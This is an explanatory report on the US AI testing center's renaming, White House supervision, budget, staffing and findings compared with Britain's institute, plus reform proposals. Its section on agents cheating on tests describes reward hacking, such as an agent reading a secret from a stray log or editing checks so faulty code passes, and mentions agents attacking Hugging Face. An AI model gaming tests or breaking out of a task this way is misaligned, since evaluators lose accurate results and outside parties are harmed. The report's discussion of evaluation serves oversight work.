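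Two unnamed officials explained the background differently. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the Center six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost the job. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the Center's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Each account favors the speaker's side, since Lutnick shared control willingly in the first and the White House stepped in to fix a problem in the second. They can both be true if joint management began in April and worked badly. The invitation would also help explain how Cairncross, who did not work for Commerce, could reportedly tell the Center in June to stop publishing.

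The Associated Press reported in November that, according to two former government officials, officials at the Center had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office. The AP did not identify the office, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the Center.

"Informally" suggests that the legal structure stayed the same. The Center still belonged to NIST, and Lutnick could still give it orders. Under an informal arrangement, a presidential adviser might phone one of the three officials on Monday and ask for an assessment of a new model by Friday. The official would take two testers off another project, the adviser would get the results first, and Raman would hear about it afterwards.

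Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the Center's findings in deference to the technology industry, the Associated Press reported. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped the government would rely on "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to the administration's wider pattern of treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this overshadowed the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

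An adviser who receives test results first could press the testers in ways that help or hurt a developer, without changing any numbers. If they found that a new American model was very good at breaking into networks, and its developer was on good terms with the president, the adviser could ask for another round of tests and let the release go ahead in the meantime. If the company was out of favour, as Anthropic was in the spring, he could ask the testers to keep looking until they found something serious.

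Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could give the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for prominence is fairly strong, because the Center had little say in the export controls in June. Before the government orders a company to shut down a model, an official who works for Kratsios could tell him in person that a jailbreak affects only a few kinds of request.

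The hope for more money is less well supported. Congress sets the Center's budget, and there is no public sign that the White House asked for a larger one as part of the new arrangement.

The critics' word "independence" also needs qualifying, because the Center was never legally independent. Lutnick could rewrite its tasks at will, and the White House had reportedly stopped its publications months before the reporting line existed. But the Center was part of a measurement agency that companies and foreign governments trusted partly because it kept out of politics. Private advice to the White House would do little damage to that trust if Raman still decided what the Center published, but the critics are right if the advisers who receive it also decide what the public sees.

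Later in November, Trump replaced Cairncross, one of the Center's two supervisors, with Kirsten Davies, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Davies was the Pentagon's chief information officer and had been a cybersecurity executive at Unilever. A person familiar with the change told the Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. It is not publicly known whether Davies also took over his part in supervising the Center. Because that supervision was informal, it may depend on the people involved, so it could lapse with Cairncross's departure or become stronger under a successor who knows the technical work.

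The Super Intelligence Force, a new group that coordinates AI policy across the government, may also redirect the Center. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* named its three vice chairs, who come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None of its leaders comes from Commerce. The group has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due in early 2027. Its subjects include biosecurity threats and standards for advanced models, both of which overlap with the Center's tasks.

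### The order on "super intelligence"

The Force and the renamed Center both took their names from a change in terminology. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and that the United States should call it super intelligence. Kratsios used the new term at the Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

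A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies do not have to change earlier regulations, contracts or other historical documents. The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what the field's founders had in mind. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* suggests a different motive, to improve the image of a technology that many Americans had come to dislike, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI.

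The order gives "super intelligence" (SI) the meaning that a federal statute already gives "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. In federal usage, the term therefore includes bank fraud detectors and spam filters. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best human minds.

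The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concluded that the order changes very little for now, because it amends no statute, places no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. But on 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

### When the Center became CAISSI

The order does not mention the Center, and neither Lutnick nor NIST appears to have announced the new name with a statement like the one of June 2025. NIST last edited its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on the afternoon of 30 September 2026, so it must have retitled the page by then. Reuters was calling the Center CAISSI by 12 October. NIST therefore probably renamed the Center between those dates, or on the day of the order.

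The new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, does more than replace "AI" with "SI". It also puts innovation ahead of standards, while keeping an abbreviation close to the old one. Neither change has an official explanation. The order could permit a new name because no statute sets the office's name. If Congress passed Obernolte's bill, the law would put "AI" back in the name.

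NIST now uses the old and new terms side by side. In mid-November, it listed new guidance on "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation" above older news items that still used the name CAISI. The new terms may be awkward abroad, where standards committees and partner institutes still write about AI. A Japanese researcher, for example, might reasonably expect NIST's 24 November draft on measuring "SI-driven uplift" to be about systems that do not exist yet.

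The Pentagon made a similar change in November, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. According to ExecutiveGov, the department said existing programmes, open solicitations and company partnerships would continue as before.

### The two task lists compared

The Center's tasks are also almost unchanged. The table compares Lutnick's June 2025 list with the list on the Center's web page in late November 2026.

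| Part of the text | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | "commercial AI systems" | "commercial SI systems" |
| 1. Guidelines and voluntary standards | Security of "AI systems"; help for industry with the "NIST Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations" | Security of "SI systems"; help for industry with "NIST staff" |
| 2. Agreements with developers and testing | "AI developers", "AI capabilities" | "SI developers", "SI capabilities"; the same three example risks |
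| 3. Capabilities, adoption and competition | "AI" three times | "SI" three times |
| 4. Threats from adversaries' systems | "adversaries' AI systems" | "adversaries' SI systems" |
| 5. Work with other agencies | Five partners, including the Department of Defense | The same five |
| 6. Foreign regulation and international standards | Work with the "NIST Information Technology Laboratory" on "AI standards" | Work with "NIST staff" on "SI standards" |

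NIST changed "AI" to "SI" in nine places, and the editing seems to have been fairly mechanical. It left "Department of Defense" in the fifth task, although Trump had authorized the name Department of War in September 2025.

The only other change removes the Information Technology Laboratory, which houses most of NIST's remaining fairness work, from the list. The first task in the 2025 list, as reproduced by SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes technology-based economic development, named the Laboratory as a partner in helping industry with standards. The passage on international standards, which ETCentric printed as a separate item, also named it. The order on "super intelligence" cannot explain the edit, because the Laboratory's name contains neither of the forbidden terms. NIST does not appear to have explained or dated the edit, so it could have been made at any time between June 2025 and November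 2026.

The new wording probably has little practical effect. In early 2026 the Center and the Laboratory were still working together on standards for AI agents, and "NIST staff" includes the people at the Laboratory. But it also includes the Center's own employees. Read literally, the new wording would let the Center do the standards work in the first and sixth tasks by itself, whereas the old wording named a partner. The Center's leaders could then reduce the Laboratory's role in standards without having to explain a departure from the charter.

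In 2025 Lutnick changed the tasks along with the name. The 2026 renaming left the tasks unchanged, so it did not affect what the Center may test. But by late 2026 the Center had no permanent director, some of its officials answered at least informally to the White House, and it had published no assessment of a model since July. The task lists do not show these changes because the charter does not regulate who supervises the Center or whether it must publish its results.

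The new vocabulary could still affect the tasks later. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a proposed legal definition of "super intelligence" that reflects the capabilities of the most advanced systems. Only Congress can put such a definition into law, Arnold & Porter noted, and the order does not require the proposal to be public. A definition limited to the most capable systems would match the ordinary meaning of the term but would suit the Center's charter badly, because the third and fourth tasks now cover adversaries' "SI systems". A Chinese open-weight model several months behind the American ones might fall outside that phrase, although assessing such models has been the Center's main public work since 2025.

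## Testing capacity after the change, compared with Britain

The second renaming did not change the Center's tasks, so its testing capacity depends on its staff, budget and access to models. Its findings are the best evidence of how well it uses these resources. UK AISI is the natural comparison because it does similar work on many of the same models and also dropped "safety" from its name.

### Britain's change of name

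The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, less than four months before Lutnick's announcement, according to a note in the institute's *Fourth progress report*. Like the American government, it moved its testers towards security and away from social harms such as bias. Lutnick also gave the Center commercial tasks, such as tracking how far foreign models had spread, while Britain published no comparable instructions.

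The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name, but it still has far more money and staff than the Center. Its lead is older than both name changes, including the American one in June 2025. By May 2024 UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. It had tested public models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, autonomy and weak safeguards, and had released its testing software, Inspect. The American institute had appointed its first director only three months earlier.

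### People

NIST does not appear to have published a headcount for the Institute before June 2025, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people it gained or lost with the change. The best later figure, roughly thirty staff in May 2026, comes second-hand from stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026), a personal blog that cites Federal News Network. The figure is plausible given the budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and overheads, so a $10 million budget would pay for about 28 people.

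Axios reported that the layoffs of early 2025, which had threatened most of the Institute's staff, included none of NIST's technical employees. The people known by name to have left were directors. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments" (Fortune, 2026).

When she left as director, Kelly wrote that no other group in the federal government could match the Institute's technical skill. Transformer gave a similar assessment in July 2026, writing that the Center was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its example was Paul Christiano, the Center's head of AI safety, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what their developers intend.

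NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, a page last updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams, which work on agent security, chemistry and biology, cyber capabilities, the assessment of frontier models, the use of AI in real workplaces, and partnerships. The frontier team's duties still include working with developers on evaluations before release. None of the teams is responsible for work with civil society organizations, which the Department of Commerce appointed Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist on leave, to lead in 2024. The Center seems to have kept its testing expertise but given up much of its contact with outside groups.

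Its hiring has also stopped, at least for now. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply for federal jobs, guest research posts and nonprofit collaborations, and in March Smith was still reporting on the expansion. By the end of September 2026 each of the six teams was "not hiring at this time", although one still took research associates through the National Academies. The Center may have filled its posts, or may have been waiting for its next budget, since the federal financial year ends on 30 September. While hiring was stopped, it could not easily replace anyone who left. AP reported in November that the Center had "experienced departures", without saying how many. Reuters reported that the White House planned to bring over three of its senior officials, who would be about a tenth of a staff of thirty.

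Transformer reported that UK AISI has more than three times the Center's staff. That would be more than ninety people if the Center has thirty.

Money alone would not close that gap quickly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organization that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government before they return to industry. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $195,000 in Washington, and IFP thinks the Center would have to use special pay authorities to hire senior researchers. The Center also employs only American citizens and expects them to work in person. The White House probably made it even harder to recruit from the leading companies when it removed Collin Burns, apparently because he came from Anthropic.

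### Money

The Center's budget stayed at $10 million a year through the renaming, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Published comparisons with Britain roughly agree on British spending but differ on the Center's budget. AP reported in November 2026 that the Center's budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It used a figure of $10 million for the Center, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had "almost six times" the Center's funding. It used a figure of $15 million, which implies a British budget of a little under $90 million.

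The additional $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for new technology in federal agencies. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so Transformer wrote while the Center still had it, and AP wrote after fiscal 2026 had ended. Both figures may have been right when they appeared, in which case the Center had less money in November than in July. IFP also notes that the loan was mainly for testing AI and helping federal agencies adopt it securely, which is narrower than the Center's whole mission.

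The Federation of American Scientists put the ratio at roughly one-tenth in 2025. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. The absolute gap is also large, and it is a better guide to what the Center needs, because testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks costs about the same in either country.

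The administration asked for more money for the Center in fiscal 2027, requesting an $11 million base and $16 million for faster tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress, for a total of $27 million. According to IFP, officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The request is evidence that the White House did not want the Center to decline, although White House officials later stopped the Center's reports.

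### Access and findings

The Center has gained most in access to developers' models. By May 2026 it had agreements with five American developers, up from two when Lutnick renamed it, Axios reported. Britain's access became less secure that autumn, when Anthropic twice declined to submit a model to UK AISI.

Developers have nevertheless credited British testers with more findings. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the Center found. In 2025, though, OpenAI publicly credited the Center with finding two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent.

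The Center may have found less than UK AISI because it has a third of the staff. It may also have found things that companies could not publish, since its 2026 agreements allow classified testing. But UK AISI also tests for dangers that governments keep secret, and developers still published plenty of its findings. Some findings credited to UK AISI could come from joint work, because the two bodies have agreed to share research and testing. Counting credits is also only a rough measure of what the testers did, because developers write the cards and choose what to include. The Center's own reports, all on Chinese models, have not made up the difference in published findings.

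According to Transformer, UK AISI also had more influence within its government than CAISI did. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. People with these connections can pass on a finding without waiting for a formal report.

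### Agents that cheat on tests

An evaluation finding is of little use if the model cheated to get its score. "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", a post on the Center's research blog, covers this problem. NIST still featured the post on the Center's front page in late November 2026.

The Center's agent security team lists reward hacking, in which an agent passes a test without doing the intended task, among the risks it assesses. For example, an agent asked to break into a program and retrieve a secret string might instead find the string in a log file that somebody forgot to delete. The testers would record a successful attack that never took place and overestimate how dangerous the model is. In a programming test, an agent might edit the checks so that its faulty code passes, and a customer would overestimate how useful it is.

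IFP points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed until something worked, or failed because the question was flawed. If one run produces a hundred pages and the testers run a task fifty times, they have 5,000 pages to check for that task. They can have another model read most of them, but somebody must still check that model's judgement.

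An agent that takes a shortcut inside a test may also take one that leads outside it. OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Kimi K3 reportedly did so later. These incidents fell within the remit of the Center's agent security team, but the Center does not appear to have published an account of any of them. NIST's public response was the general guidance it issued in October on handling such incidents.

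The companies and the investigators they chose publicly explained the year's most alarming agent failures, but the government's testers did not. The halt to the Center's reports might explain this, and its staff may have briefed officials privately.

### What the Center lacks

Few people who follow the Center think it has lost its ability to test. It has continued its work on frontier models, and *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, called the Center's evaluations consistently rigorous and said they had earned it credibility with industry and government. Transformer concluded that the Center "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined".

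The case for calling the Center "sidelined" is strong, because it had little influence on the decisions about Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, it was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to its testers. Much of the industry would like the testers to have more influence, because of their technical expertise and existing agreements, according to an August news report carried by KQ2, a local television station.

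IFP and the Federation of American Scientists put more weight on size. According to IFP, the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5 caught the government largely unprepared despite a year of warnings, and the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks later. The workload also grows with each agreement. If the five developers each release four major models a year and the cyber team needs two weeks to test each one, this work will take forty weeks of the year, not counting tests of Chinese models.

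More money would help with that workload, but it probably would not have changed the decisions of June 2026, when the Center was not included in the discussion. A larger budget might eventually get it included, since officials are more likely to consult an office that can answer within a day, but that would be slow and uncertain.

### Proposals to strengthen it

Most proposals start with money, and they range widely.

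| Proposal | Annual sum | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | The present work, with a basis in law |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards, with little capacity for industry or foreign partners |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of frontier and Chinese models |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | Everything IFP thinks the AI Action Plan asks of the Center on readiness |
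| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | A larger Center outside NIST that licenses private auditors |
| Federation of American Scientists' "CAISI+" | $67–155 million, after $155–275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff, secure computers and emergency advice to the president |

Obernolte thinks his own bill is too modest and that the Center will need closer to $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the Center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Transformer's sources instead blamed a rule that caps such bills at a level set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million, which is less than the White House requested. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that with $20 million the Center could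 do what it already does, "maybe a little bit better".

Commerce could also find money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible. Raising the Center's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST and is the Center's acting director, would be well placed to argue for this, but other laboratories would lose the money. IFP suggests looking at the Center's overlap with the Information Technology Laboratory, which does most of NIST's remaining fairness work, so strengthening the Center's security testing could weaken that work.

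IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects. This would help with recruitment, but if AI developers became large donors, people would reasonably ask whether the Center could be strict with them.

Proposals about authority would change more. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that the White House study whether the Center needs a legal right of access to models, and whether the government needs a system for reporting AI incidents, with subpoena powers like those of the board that investigates plane crashes. With such powers, federal investigators could have demanded OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack instead of depending on what the company shared. The Federation also proposes making the Center's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, which would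 address the complaint about influence more directly than any budget increase.

The same memo argues for a highly secure computing cluster. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and a government computer holding the weights of an unreleased American model would be a target for foreign spies. The cluster might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than developers use for training, but securing it would be expensive. Without a secure cluster, the Center would have to leave such models on the developer's own machines, which would limit what its testers can examine.

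Some lawmakers have considered moving the Center to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. The Department of Commerce, where the Center is now, exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault with American products. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience keeping secrets. Anthropic would find it harder to send an unreleased model to the Department of War, after its quarrel with that department. A move would also take time, and the Center would lose the reputation for neutral measurement it has as part of NIST.

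### Would more testing slow down releases?

OpenAI had asked policymakers for more money and support for the Center, but it disliked the government's control over GPT-5.6. Lau and colleagues describe a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release a departure from the company's "preferred" method and hoped for a more "sustainable" arrangement.

David Sacks's worry that overzealous testing would slow releases is reasonable, even for people who want dangerous models held back, because delays cause harm. When the export controls shut off Anthropic's models in June, the legal software company Legion LegalTech sued the government, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada. A hospital or small software firm that has built its work around one model may not be able to switch to another in a week.

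In June, the delay came from officials deciding what to do about a jailbreak, not from the Center's tests. A better-staffed Center might shorten such delays, because it could assess a jailbreak within days and give officials a common set of facts. IFP adds that engineers can often reuse a set of tests for years, so money spent early reduces the work for each new model. Developers could also submit versions during training, which would let testers finish much of their work before launch.

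Testing would slow releases more if the law required the Center to examine every major model and its staff stayed at thirty, because developers could have to wait their turn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in June, with mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block high-risk models. His plan covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. Outside testers would shorten the wait, but the government would still need enough experts of its own to judge their results.
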